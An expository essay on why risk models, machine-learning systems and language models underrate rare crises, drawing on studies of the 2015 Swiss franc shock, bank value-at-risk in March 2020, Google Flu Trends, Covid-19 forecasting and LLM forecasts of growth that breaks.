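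For several years, for example, the Swiss National Bank stopped the franc from rising above a fixed rate of 1.20 to the euro, so the exchange rate hardly moved. On 15 January 2015 the bank gave up the policy, and the franc rose 16% in a day. Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, fitted standard models to the previous 1,000 days and calculated the probability each gave to such a move. For two of them the probability was too small to compute. A model with fatter tails than the normal distribution implied a move that large once in 2.1 million years, and extreme value theory implied one once a century.

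The last two estimates differ by a factor of about 20,000 even though the models used the same data, so much of the error came from the form of the models. The data went back to early 2011 and included some sharp movements later that year. Extreme value theory uses the largest movements regardless of when they happened, while the fat-tailed model relied heavily on recent volatility. This probably explains most of the difference. None of the models used the most relevant evidence, that the central bank was spending more and more to hold the exchange rate. As Danielsson points out, anyone who knew this could have seen that the policy might end and that the franc would then jump.

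Danielsson also argues that one cannot learn how banks behave in a crisis from data on ordinary days. According to a 2024 column summarised on his website, Models and Risk, banks pursue profit on almost every day but suddenly switch to trying to survive when a crisis comes. A bank that normally buys when prices dip may then sell everything it can. More data from normal times would not help a model predict this regime change.

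Machine learning does not remove the problem. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Danielsson notes that a crisis comes about once in 43 years, so the terabytes of data that markets produce every day are nearly all about ordinary conditions. AI systems are good at finding patterns in such data, but they would have little to learn from for the most important decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add that every crisis is different, so even data covering several crises may not describe the next one.

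### March 2020

Covid-19 tested these models. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) counted the days on which each of nine of the largest American banks would have lost more than its value at risk if it had kept the previous day's holdings. At the 1% level, each bank should have had about 0.6 such days in the first quarter of 2020, but the average was 6.3.

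Abboud and colleagues blame the markets more than the models, because the alternatives they tried did no better. On a simple mix of shares and bonds, historical simulation using the previous year's prices failed on nine days. A GARCH model, which raises its volatility estimate quickly after large price moves, failed on six days when refitted daily and on nine with its coefficients fixed at their 2019 values. But all of these models learned from about a year of data, so missing data could also explain why they all failed.

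Data from 2008 would have helped only partly. Most of the market variables that drove the banks' losses had larger one-day moves in March 2020 than in the 2008 crisis. On 12 March the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points, while a rise of 7.0 would have ranked among the largest 1% of daily moves in the earlier crisis. American rules already required banks to hold capital against a second value at risk, calculated from the most stressful period on record, which before Covid was almost always 2008. Despite the failed estimates, the trading desks did not lose money overall, because their trading during the day earned more than their existing holdings lost.

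Evidence on machine learning is thinner. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88% of British bank assets. Around 35% reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). The survey did not measure the size of the harm or whether the models had predicted too much risk or too little. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, think the likely cause was large movements in unemployment and in the number of borrowers allowed to postpone mortgage payments. These movements also forced banks to recalibrate their traditional models.

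An unfamiliar crisis can lead credit models to overestimate losses as well as underestimate them. *From one extreme to another*, a 2021 article from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some models led banks to set aside too much money for bad loans in 2020, then produced figures that lenders considered too low in 2021. Government relief may explain the first error, because it kept borrowers paying and gave banks up to $300 billion in indirect support, as Feldman and Schmidt (2021) estimate in *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*. Models fitted to earlier recessions were not based on data that combined mass unemployment with aid on that scale.

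Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a platform that connects small American businesses with dozens of online lenders that rely on models. In March 2020 applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. The lenders barely changed their terms for businesses more exposed to the pandemic and did not shift towards safer borrowers. Then many of them stopped lending. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their old models until they realised the models no longer worked.

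An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), put more weight on lenders' shortage of funds. Adjusted for applicants' characteristics, the chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March 2020. These lenders have no deposits and depend on credit lines and investors, who may withdraw when existing loans lose value. Lenders with the riskiest customers tended to stop first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom the others turned down. A shortage of funds explains this pattern well. Model failure more easily explains why lenders hardly changed their terms beforehand, and both causes may have contributed.

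Training investment models on more history may not make them reliable in a crisis. Risk.net's *Model misfires raise questions over training data* describes how machine-learning models trained on long histories did badly in 2020. Michael Heldmann, who manages equity funds, said they failed "pretty spectacularly". Several decades of data would have included the 2008 crash, so a lack of crises in the data probably doesn't explain the failure. The models may instead have learned patterns that no longer held. But this is one manager's account, and a model that picks the wrong shares has not necessarily underestimated the risk of a crash.

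### Many firms, similar models

An error in one bank's model matters less if other banks' models have different errors. In the example above, a rise in volatility forced a bank to sell three-quarters of its assets. Some of its competitors may be free to buy if they use other models, but if they all use the same one, they must all sell at once. Different companies' models can also share errors when they learn from the same data, which may be why the AI weather models missed the same record-breaking events.

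In a 2020 article in the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin*, Bholat and colleagues warned that banks using the same outside supplier and machine-learning model could start to behave alike and endanger the whole financial system. Their survey found that smaller banks in particular were buying more from outside suppliers. In a September 2025 column listed on Models and Risk, Danielsson urged supervisors to monitor how much of the financial sector depends on the same AI vendors.

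Similar models need not make a crisis worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either amplify a shock or calm it, depending on how firms respond to one another. Fast AI systems may turn a fall in prices into a crash within minutes if each firm gains by selling before the rest, but their speed could help prices recover if each firm expects the others to hold. Data from calm periods contain little evidence about which will happen.

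### Can machine learning forecast market stress?

Some researchers have had success with machine learning in this area. Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describe two studies in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), and each co-wrote one of the studies.

Aldasoro and colleagues (2025) built daily indicators of stress in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the range of possible conditions up to a year ahead. For the 90% quantile of currency-market stress three months ahead, the forest's error was up to 27% lower than that of a standard method that extrapolates from past values. The error measure was quantile loss, which at this level penalises a forecast nine times as heavily for being too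 low as for being too high by the same amount. Flows of money into riskier funds were among the best predictors, which fits the view that investors take too much risk in calm periods.

The indicators show stress during the European debt crisis of 2011–12, the Swiss franc's jump in 2015, the Brexit referendum in 2016 and the pandemic in 2020. It is unclear from the article which of these episodes the forests were trained on and which they had to predict. Conditions should, by definition, be worse than the 90% quantile a tenth of the time, so accuracy at that level is weak evidence of how well the forests would predict a crisis that comes once in decades.

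In the second study, Aquilina and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence, on more than a hundred daily financial variables up to the end of 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2024. The network predicted disruption in the currency market 60 business days ahead. They measured disruption as the gap between the price of yen bought directly with euros and the price of yen bought through a third currency, a gap that traders normally close within seconds. The network signalled higher risk before the American bank failures of March 2023, although none of its inputs was directly about banks. It failed to predict the disruption at the start of the pandemic, which began outside the financial system. The test period contained nothing as severe as 2008 or March 2020, so the network's successes were in predicting moderate stress.

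Aquilina and colleagues also gave the network's signals to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with news from July 2023, to look for causes of the bond-market turmoil that October. The language model found plausible warnings in the news. But the model was released in 2025, and its training data may have included accounts of the turmoil, so this result is only weak evidence that the method could have predicted it.

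*ReSGA* (Zhang, Zhu and Zhu, June 2026) describes a much larger model, a network with millions of parameters trained to predict value at risk and expected shortfall for individual American shares. The data cover more than 40,000 shares from 1926 to 2023, with 153 facts about each company, such as its size and recent returns. The network groups companies that behave alike and searches the past for similar situations, so its forecasts for a share with a short, calm record can draw on the records of other shares. It had a lower average error than twelve competing models on data it had not trained on, and it gave reliable forecasts for five other countries without retraining.

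The data include the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2008 and 2020, so the study tests learning from a record that contains crises. Adding data consistently improved the forecasts, but adding parameters did not. That supports the view that data are the main constraint, although Zhang, Zhu and Zhu varied the amount of data and did not test the effect of removing the crashes. An average over thousands of shares and many months is also weak evidence about the next crash. Like the lender's million loans, 40,000 shares provide few independent examples of a crash.

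## Was missing data the reason pandemic forecasts failed?

People often confuse two kinds of pandemic forecast. Some estimate how often severe pandemics occur and how many people they might kill, which insurers and health ministries need to know in quiet years. Others predict cases or deaths a few weeks ahead once a pandemic has begun, so that hospitals can prepare. Missing data is a problem for estimates of frequency because a century can pass between severe pandemics. It should matter less for forecasts made during a pandemic, when new figures arrive every day. If missing data had caused the early errors in Covid-19 forecasts, forecasts for the United States should have been better by late 2021, after several waves.

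### How often a severe pandemic comes

The decades before Covid were a calm period. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* used deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011 to estimate that each year has a 3% chance of exceeding the highest annual rate in the data, 12 deaths per 100,000 people. This estimate helps a hospital plan for a bad winter. But the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed about 570 per 100,000 people worldwide each year, and the 33-year record contains nothing similar.

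Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a much longer record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had ended many of them. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population.

Their method estimates occurrence and severity separately. If n epidemics occur in a year, and each has a probability P(i) of staying at or below intensity i, the chance that at least one exceeds i is 1 − P(i)^n. The fitted distribution of intensity has a very fat tail, in which an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Marani and colleagues assumed that this distribution had stayed the same for four centuries. They let the number of epidemics vary, because it had changed ninefold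 over the period. With the number seen between 2000 and 2019, they found:

| Event at least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average gap between such events |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, as recorded by 2021 | 0.33 | 59 years |
| Covid-19, if no one had tried to contain it | 2.63 | 209 years |
| Spanish flu | 5.7 | 400 years |

The middle row assumes eight times as many deaths, the highest ratio earlier modelling found for some countries. A gap of 209 years implies a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in a 100-year life. Marani and colleagues left Covid out of the data because it was still active, so its recent occurrence did not affect the 59-year figure.

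A long record doesn't always give a higher estimate of risk than a short, calm one. No epidemic from 1920 to 2019 was as intense as the Spanish flu, and the Jeffreys estimate for a hundred years without one is 0.5% a year, twice Marani and colleagues' estimate from a longer record. The longer record does add evidence about how severe epidemics can be and how much their frequency can change. Around 1918, when epidemics were more common, the average gap between events like the Spanish flu was 91 years by Marani and colleagues' method. New diseases now pass from animals to people more often as people alter the environment. If that tripled the number of epidemics, the average gap would fall from 400 years to 127.

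### Can old death tolls be trusted?

Many historical death tolls are guesses. Marani and colleagues changed each intensity at random by up to 50%, and the estimated time between epidemics as intense as the Spanish flu stayed between 332 and 489 years. This check covers random errors but not errors that all go in the same direction. If chroniclers tended to overlook mild epidemics, for example, severe ones would make up too large a share of the record. Counts of epidemics also depend on who kept records. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* found 5,338 Chinese records of epidemics up to 1911, only 247 from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

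Marani and colleagues also estimated present-day risk using a distribution of severity from a time when doctors had few effective drugs. The result may be too high because of modern medicine, or too low because of air travel. Dropping the years after 1945 keeps the data consistent but removes the best evidence on how much medicine has helped.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied total deaths in 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, going back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics account for most of the deaths. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average.

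An infinite average is impossible here, since no disease can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the tail. With L as the smallest toll and H as the world's population, they replaced each toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The average death toll in the record of past epidemics is too low because the record probably does not contain the worst epidemic possible. "Tail risk of contagious diseases" corrects for this by rescaling the tolls so that the largest possible one, the entire world population, becomes infinite. With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 1 million hardly changes, and a toll of 1 billion becomes about 1.07 billion. The paper fits a fat tail to the rescaled tolls and converts the result back. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million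 in the data. The average for all epidemics rises from 4.9 million to 7 million.

Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether bad data would change their result. They varied each death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 runs, and dropped up to seven epidemics at random in another 10,000. The tail remained just as fat. But 20% is a narrow margin when their own table puts the toll of the Spanish flu anywhere from 17 to 100 million. They also report that the lowest and highest estimates lead to the same conclusions, which is a more convincing check.

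The shape of the tail is less certain. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), Corral showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. Corral could not rule out a power law for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal did significantly better once smaller epidemics were included. The most extreme epidemics are more likely under the power law, but the raw average looks too low under either distribution. Corral's fitted log-normal has an average of about 25 million deaths, or about 11 million after excluding tolls larger than the world's population.

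Missing data does cause errors in estimates of how often pandemics occur and how large they are. A longer record helps, but it cannot establish how much the risk has changed since 1945.

### Small errors in growth, large errors in deaths

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has a fat one. Suppose deaths grow exponentially, so that the total after time t is X = e^(rt), and X has a Pareto tail, P(X > x) = x^(−α). The chance that the growth rate r exceeds s is then P(X > e^(st)) = e^(−αst), so r has an exponential distribution.

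While an epidemic is growing, a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast. Cases that double every week multiply by 1,024 in ten weeks, while cases that grow by a factor of 2.2 each week multiply by about 2,700. A forecaster who is only 10% out on the weekly factor is therefore wrong about the final number by a factor of 2.6, and the error grows if the rate changes along the way.

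### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008, estimated how much flu there was in the current week, before doctors' reports came in. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the share of visits to doctors that were for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 queries that matched best. The model was a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

ln(I/(1 − I)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Q/(1 − Q)),

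where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that used the chosen queries. The engineers fitted it to data from 2003 to 2007, which included only seasonal flu. In the next season it did very well, with an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*.

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, started a pandemic, and the model almost completely missed its first wave. Google refitted the model that September with data from the first months of the pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared what each version had estimated at the time with doctors' reports. The table adds up, over the weeks of each outbreak, the percentage points by which flu-like visits exceeded their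 normal level:

| Outbreak | Doctors' reports | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Autumn 2009 (refitted model) | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Winter 2012–13 (refitted model) | 27.3 | 73.2 |

The improvement by autumn 2009 is good evidence for the missing-data explanation. Adding a few months of pandemic data reduced the error from an almost total miss to an underestimate of about a quarter. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that refitting the model raised its correlation with doctors' reports in the spring wave from 0.29 to 0.95. This increase is weaker evidence, because the refitted model was fitted to data from that same wave.

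Changed behaviour also played a part. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made fewer of them than the number of flu cases suggested. The outbreak also began in spring, when people may describe their symptoms differently. Yet the query "symptoms of flu" kept tracking doctors' reports, while "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell behind. All three had tracked flu closely in the calm years, so without data from a pandemic, the model's training data could not show which would fail when behaviour changed.

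The refitted model had a pandemic in its data, yet it overestimated the ordinary, moderately severe 2012–13 season by a factor of 2.7, so missing pandemic data does not explain that failure. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, but they could not check because Google had not published the queries. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

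Olson and colleagues also criticise the use of correlation as a test. A high correlation means that a model's timing is right, but it can still badly misjudge the size of an outbreak. In 2012–13 the model's estimates rose and fell almost perfectly with doctors' reports but were far too high.

### The Covid-19 Forecast Hub

The best evidence on forecasts during a pandemic comes from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which a university laboratory and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in April 2020. Each week, research teams submitted forecasts with prediction intervals, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble, mostly by taking the median forecast at each quantile. The Hub also ran a simple baseline, which predicted that next week's number would equal last week's, with a range based on past week-to-week changes.

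*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen models were more accurate than the baseline. The ensemble was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The ensemble's intervals did so 90% of the time, the baseline's 88%, the median model's 79% and the worst model's 31%.

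These averages don't show how the forecasts performed when the trend changed. Cramer and colleagues looked at selected states in four waves and found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. At longer horizons, the biggest increase in error came from forecasts that were too low, which suggests that the models gave too little probability to a new rise.

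Case forecasts did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline on state-level forecasts. Across models, the 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases as little as 23% of the time. Forecasts of a rise were most common at the peak, when cases were about to fall.

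Lopez and colleagues also divided all weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases and scored the forecasts in each. This method favours forecasters like Lerch and colleagues' "extremist" less than scoring only turning points would. Most models did worst in rising phases and second worst in falling ones. The baseline always predicted a flat line, but it beat most models in both phases because its intervals were wider.

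### Did more waves of data help?

Errors at turning points did not shrink as data accumulated. Fewer than half of case counts fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals as cases rose in the winter of 2020, again in the Delta wave of summer 2021, and again when the Omicron variant arrived that December. The CDC published its last case forecasts that month, and those from the ensemble had the worst scores of the whole period. In most places, the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

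The Delta wave is the clearest evidence that forecasts didn't fail simply for lack of data. Reported cases peaked lower than in the previous winter, so forecasters had already seen numbers that high. Omicron is weaker evidence, because it spread faster than any earlier variant and caused far more cases. Forecasters did have less data than fifty states' records suggest, because the same variants and seasons affected every state, and there had been only about five national waves by December 2021.

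The lack of earlier waves in the training data cannot explain why the intervals were also too narrow in general. No team's 50% intervals for cases contained more than 36% of outcomes. A team can check its 50% intervals against a few months of ordinary weeks and widen them if they contain fewer than half of the outcomes. Most teams' intervals stayed too narrow, which suggests that their models or calibration were poor.

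Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases because people die some weeks after they test positive. This week's cases are therefore an early sign of next month's deaths, and almost all the death models used them. Forecasters of cases had no equally good early sign. They lacked current information about infections more than they lacked a longer history of past waves.

### Behaviour, variants, reporting and policy

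A change in behaviour can quickly make a forecast wrong. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others. After five rounds of infection, the number of new cases is 2.5 times as high. If people become cautious and each infects only 0.8 others, the number instead falls to a third of its starting level. A model that continues the old trend would overestimate new cases by a factor of more than seven. Only 7 of the 28 death models and 3 of the 26 case models assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. People may also respond to a forecast of disaster in ways that help prevent it.

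New variants have a similar effect in the other direction, by raising the number of people each patient infects. Alpha, Delta and Omicron were each regime changes because they changed the relation between past and future cases. A model could have learned from earlier waves that new variants appear, but not when the next one would come or how fast it would spread.

Reporting errors explain less of the failure than one might expect. Lopez and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they removed weeks whose figures health departments had later revised or, in a separate test, weeks with abnormal counts. Reporting delays may still have made the forecasts worse, because forecasters knew when a case had been reported but usually not when the person had been infected.

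The effect of policy is the hardest to isolate. Governments closed schools or lifted restrictions partly in response to rising or falling cases, so policy and behaviour changed together. The Hub collected finished forecasts and did not ask teams to run their models with and without particular data, so nobody can use its archive to work out how much of the error came from policy, behaviour or variants. Together, these three factors explain the repeated failures at turning points better than a lack of data on past waves does, because the failures continued after more waves had been recorded.

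### AI models that read about variants and policies

Researchers have tried to give newer AI systems this information directly. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes PandemicLLM, a version of Meta's language model LLaMA 2 further trained on Covid data. For each American state and week, it receives about 300 words on the population, vaccination, current policies and circulating variants. A second network converts recent hospital admissions into a form the language model can use, which improved accuracy by 17–24%. PandemicLLM then predicts whether admissions one or three weeks later will be substantially lower, moderately lower, unchanged, moderately higher or substantially higher.

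Adding information about variants improved PandemicLLM's forecasts without retraining. This is encouraging because a health agency may know that a variant spreads faster before it causes a wave. A news summary, Particle.news' *PandemicLLM Harnesses AI to Transform Epidemic Forecasting*, also reports that the model beat CDC-endorsed tools in volatile periods.

However, the test period was easier to forecast than the turning points of 2021. The data began in January 2021 and the test covered 16 weeks from September 2022 to January 2023, so the model had already trained on the Delta wave and the first Omicron wave. The new variants in the test period were descendants of Omicron that caused no comparable surge. Hospital admissions also lag behind infections, which makes them easier to predict than cases. The top category has no upper limit, so a correct forecast of a "substantial increase" does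 not show whether the model would have underestimated the size of the increase.

*EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and Gu, 2025) adapted language models to predict infections from past cases and people's movements between places. The paper reports that this method clearly outperformed existing ones on Covid data and that larger language models did better. Movement data might reveal a change in behaviour early, but good average accuracy is weak evidence that a system can predict turning points, as the Forecast Hub's death forecasts showed. A stronger test of either system would resemble the cyclone experiment. Researchers would train it only on data from before Omicron, give it the first reports on the new variant, and see whether it predicted the surge.

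## Do language models underrate rare disasters?

The risk models and weather networks described so far learned from records with few or no crises. Large language models learn to predict the next word in text that includes many accounts of plagues, crashes, wars and hyperinflations. If missing data were the only reason models underestimate disasters, language models should do much better. But histories of crises describe the bad years in detail and skip most of the quiet ones, so text gives a better idea of how severe disasters can be than of how often they happen.

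### Too much disaster in the text, or too little

People write about what is unusual. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that English text mentions murder more often than breathing. They used the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between text and the world. A system that treated word frequency as event frequency would greatly overestimate how common violent death is.

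Human readers make a similar mistake. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites research from the 1970s and 1980s in which people overestimated memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. It links the error to media coverage. A model trained on what such people write could learn to overestimate the same hazards.

Text written by other models may have the opposite effect. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output and found that rare content disappeared first. Suppose one text in 1,000 describes a certain kind of disaster, and a model reproduces that share perfectly. A sample of 1,000 texts from the model has a 37% chance of containing no such description. A second model fitted to a sample with none would give the disaster a probability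 of zero and never write about it, so no later generation could learn of it. Chance can also raise a rare topic's share in some generations, but later generations can reverse any change except a fall to zero.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this outcome depends on throwing the original text away. When they added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the models' errors stayed within a limit. In the example, adding 1,000 generated texts with no disaster to the original 1,000 would cut the share describing a disaster to one in 2,000, not to zero. Developers still have the older human text, so disasters are unlikely to disappear from the training data completely, but their share could gradually shrink.

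Reporting bias should make disasters look too common, while model-generated text should have the opposite effect. The probability that a finished model outputs also depends on later training and on the question.

### Growth that breaks

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested how language models forecast a series that grows quickly and then stops growing. The 29 models came from seven developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. For each series, a model had to state the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of the future value. The researchers joined these into a full distribution and graded it with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold.

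They then ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the ranking by forecast accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means they are exactly reversed, with the most capable model forecasting worst.

The cleanest test used simulated epidemics. The simulation divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and the rest, who have recovered. Each day,

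new infections = β × S × I / N,

where β is the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow almost exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public health intervention cuts β by 30–70%. The language models saw the daily numbers for the first 60 days, with no labels, and forecast up to 210 days further. The prompt was therefore a calm record, even though the models' training text described many epidemics that had ended.

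Across 50 simulated epidemics, more capable models tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.62). In a control test where the series grew in a straight line and then dropped, they tended to be more accurate (+0.61), and this held when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A sudden fall therefore puts the more capable models at a disadvantage only if the growth before it accelerates.

A model that recognises exponential growth and continues it will make a far bigger error when the growth stops than a model that misses the pattern. If a series has grown from zero in a straight line for 60 days, continuing the line for another 210 days makes it 4.5 times as large. A series that doubles every ten days would become about two million times as large over the same 210 days.

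Merrill and colleagues also found the effect in a simulated world, the strategy game Freeciv. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes the benchmark, in which the evaluator stops a game between computer-controlled civilisations, gives a language model a written report on it, asks for forecasts and then lets the game continue. The correlation was +0.67 for the nearest forecasts and −0.42 for the most distant. It was negative for the four quantities that often collapse, such as a civilisation's treasury, and positive for the two that cannot easily fall.

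### Epidemics, house prices and inflation

Results on real data were similar. The models again saw numbers without labels:

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, 30 to 210 days ahead | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years ahead from December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations, one to four years ahead | −0.59 |
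| Measles in American states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent American flu seasons | +0.14, not distinguishable from zero |

Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken, so these results show that the failure occurs in real data but not how common it is. The measles test is better evidence of how common it is because it includes every state and season with adequate data, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. It covers 1,339 outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse only at longer range.

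The measles correlation is not very precise and depends heavily on three older models from the French company Mistral, which had middling capability scores and forecast unusually well. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance. The panel also contains many near-duplicates, but the correlation was negative every time the researchers picked one model at random from each of 16 releases.

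The problem does not appear with flu, so disease data alone do not cause it. The researchers attribute the difference to flu's milder growth, which leaves less room for a forecast to overshoot. A second flu test, on explosive outbreaks between 1919 and 1951, also showed no reversal, but it included only seven models and was unlikely to detect one.

### Which way the error goes

Merrill and colleagues write that more capable models "are not worse at imagining crashes". In the game and measles forecasts, the accuracy of the 10% quantile hardly depended on capability. But the more capable models set the 90% quantile higher because they extrapolated the growth further. That quantile was far above the outcome when the growth ended.

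Whether this underrates a disaster depends on which end of the range is dangerous. In an epidemic, the disaster is at the high end, so a 90% quantile that is too high overestimates the danger. For a mortgage lender, the disaster is a fall in house prices. If the upper end of a forecast's range rises with a boom while the lower end stays the same, the forecast gives no extra warning of a fall and can make the average outcome look better than it is.

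A 90% quantile should be above the outcome 90% of the time. Averaged over all the models, it was above the outcome only 61% of the time for the game quantities that often collapse, and 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead. Most measles outbreaks were therefore larger than a level that the typical model gave them only a 10% chance of exceeding, which is a clear underestimate of size. The more capable models came closer to 90%, and in most cases they did not set the quantile too high.

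They still had worse average scores because a few of their overestimates were enormous. Suppose ten outbreaks each reach 500 cases. One model sets its 90% quantile at 400 every time, so all ten outbreaks exceed it. Another sets it at 600 for eight outbreaks, 400 for one and a million for the last, so only one outbreak in ten exceeds it, as should happen with a 90% quantile. Quantile loss multiplies the error by 0.9 when the forecast is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high, so the first model's average penalty is 90 and the second's is about 10,000.

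The average score alone doesn't show which model is better for preventing a disaster. A hospital planner might prefer the second model, since its one absurd forecast is easy to spot. An automated system that ordered supplies without a human check would be safer with the first, at least until a large outbreak.

### Why the Brier score hid it

Most tests of language models as forecasters use yes-or-no questions graded with the Brier score. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, with a correlation of +0.45.

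The type of question does not cause the reversal. The researchers took the five-quantile forecasts for the quantities that often collapse and calculated the probability each gave to an outcome above the median. Graded with the Brier score, these probabilities had a correlation with capability of +0.50, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had a correlation of −0.51.

Suppose two models forecast whether an outbreak will exceed 500 cases. One puts its 90% quantile at 1,000 and the other at a million, but both give a 60% chance of more than 500. Their Brier scores on this question will be the same whatever happens, and neither can exceed 1. If the outbreak stays below 1,000 cases, the CRPS also penalizes the second model for the probability it gave to exceeding each threshold between 1,000 and a million, so the penalty grows with the size of the overshoot.

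Merrill and colleagues recommend either Brier scores at several high thresholds or a score like the CRPS. Their measles results suggest the thresholds would have to be very high. They tried nine, from a level that 90% of outbreaks exceeded to one that 10% exceeded, and the more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Most of the extra CRPS penalty must therefore come from levels that few or no outbreaks reached.

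The more capable models also gave more accurate probabilities than the weaker ones when asked whether an outbreak would be among the worst tenth. For a health official who needs to know only that, the Brier score ranks the models correctly.

### Knowledge that a forecast leaves out

An obvious objection is that the models had only bare numbers. A person who saw the same figures without a label might also extend the curve, and would be more careful on learning that they were Covid cases. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the domain named:

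| Series | Effect of naming it |
|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39 |
| House prices | Rose by 0.86, to above zero |
| Measles | Rose by 0.36 |
| Simulated epidemics | Rose by 0.24 |
| Hyperinflation | No change |

Ignorance of the episodes does not explain the hyperinflation result. The researchers asked four of the models what was happening in each country's economy at the time, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified an inflation crisis. Both misses were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, and they accurately described the boom before the crisis.

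In one case, a model mentioned that the trend might break, but this had little effect on its forecast. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty. But following the trend". Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The 46 correct answers are weaker evidence of unused knowledge than they may seem. A model can recognise that a country had hyperinflation without knowing when it ended, and only knowing when it ended would have fixed the forecast. The Covid prompt, by contrast, named the country and the starting date, so a model could have improved its forecast by remembering what happened next. That success may not carry over to future pandemics, whose course no model can remember.

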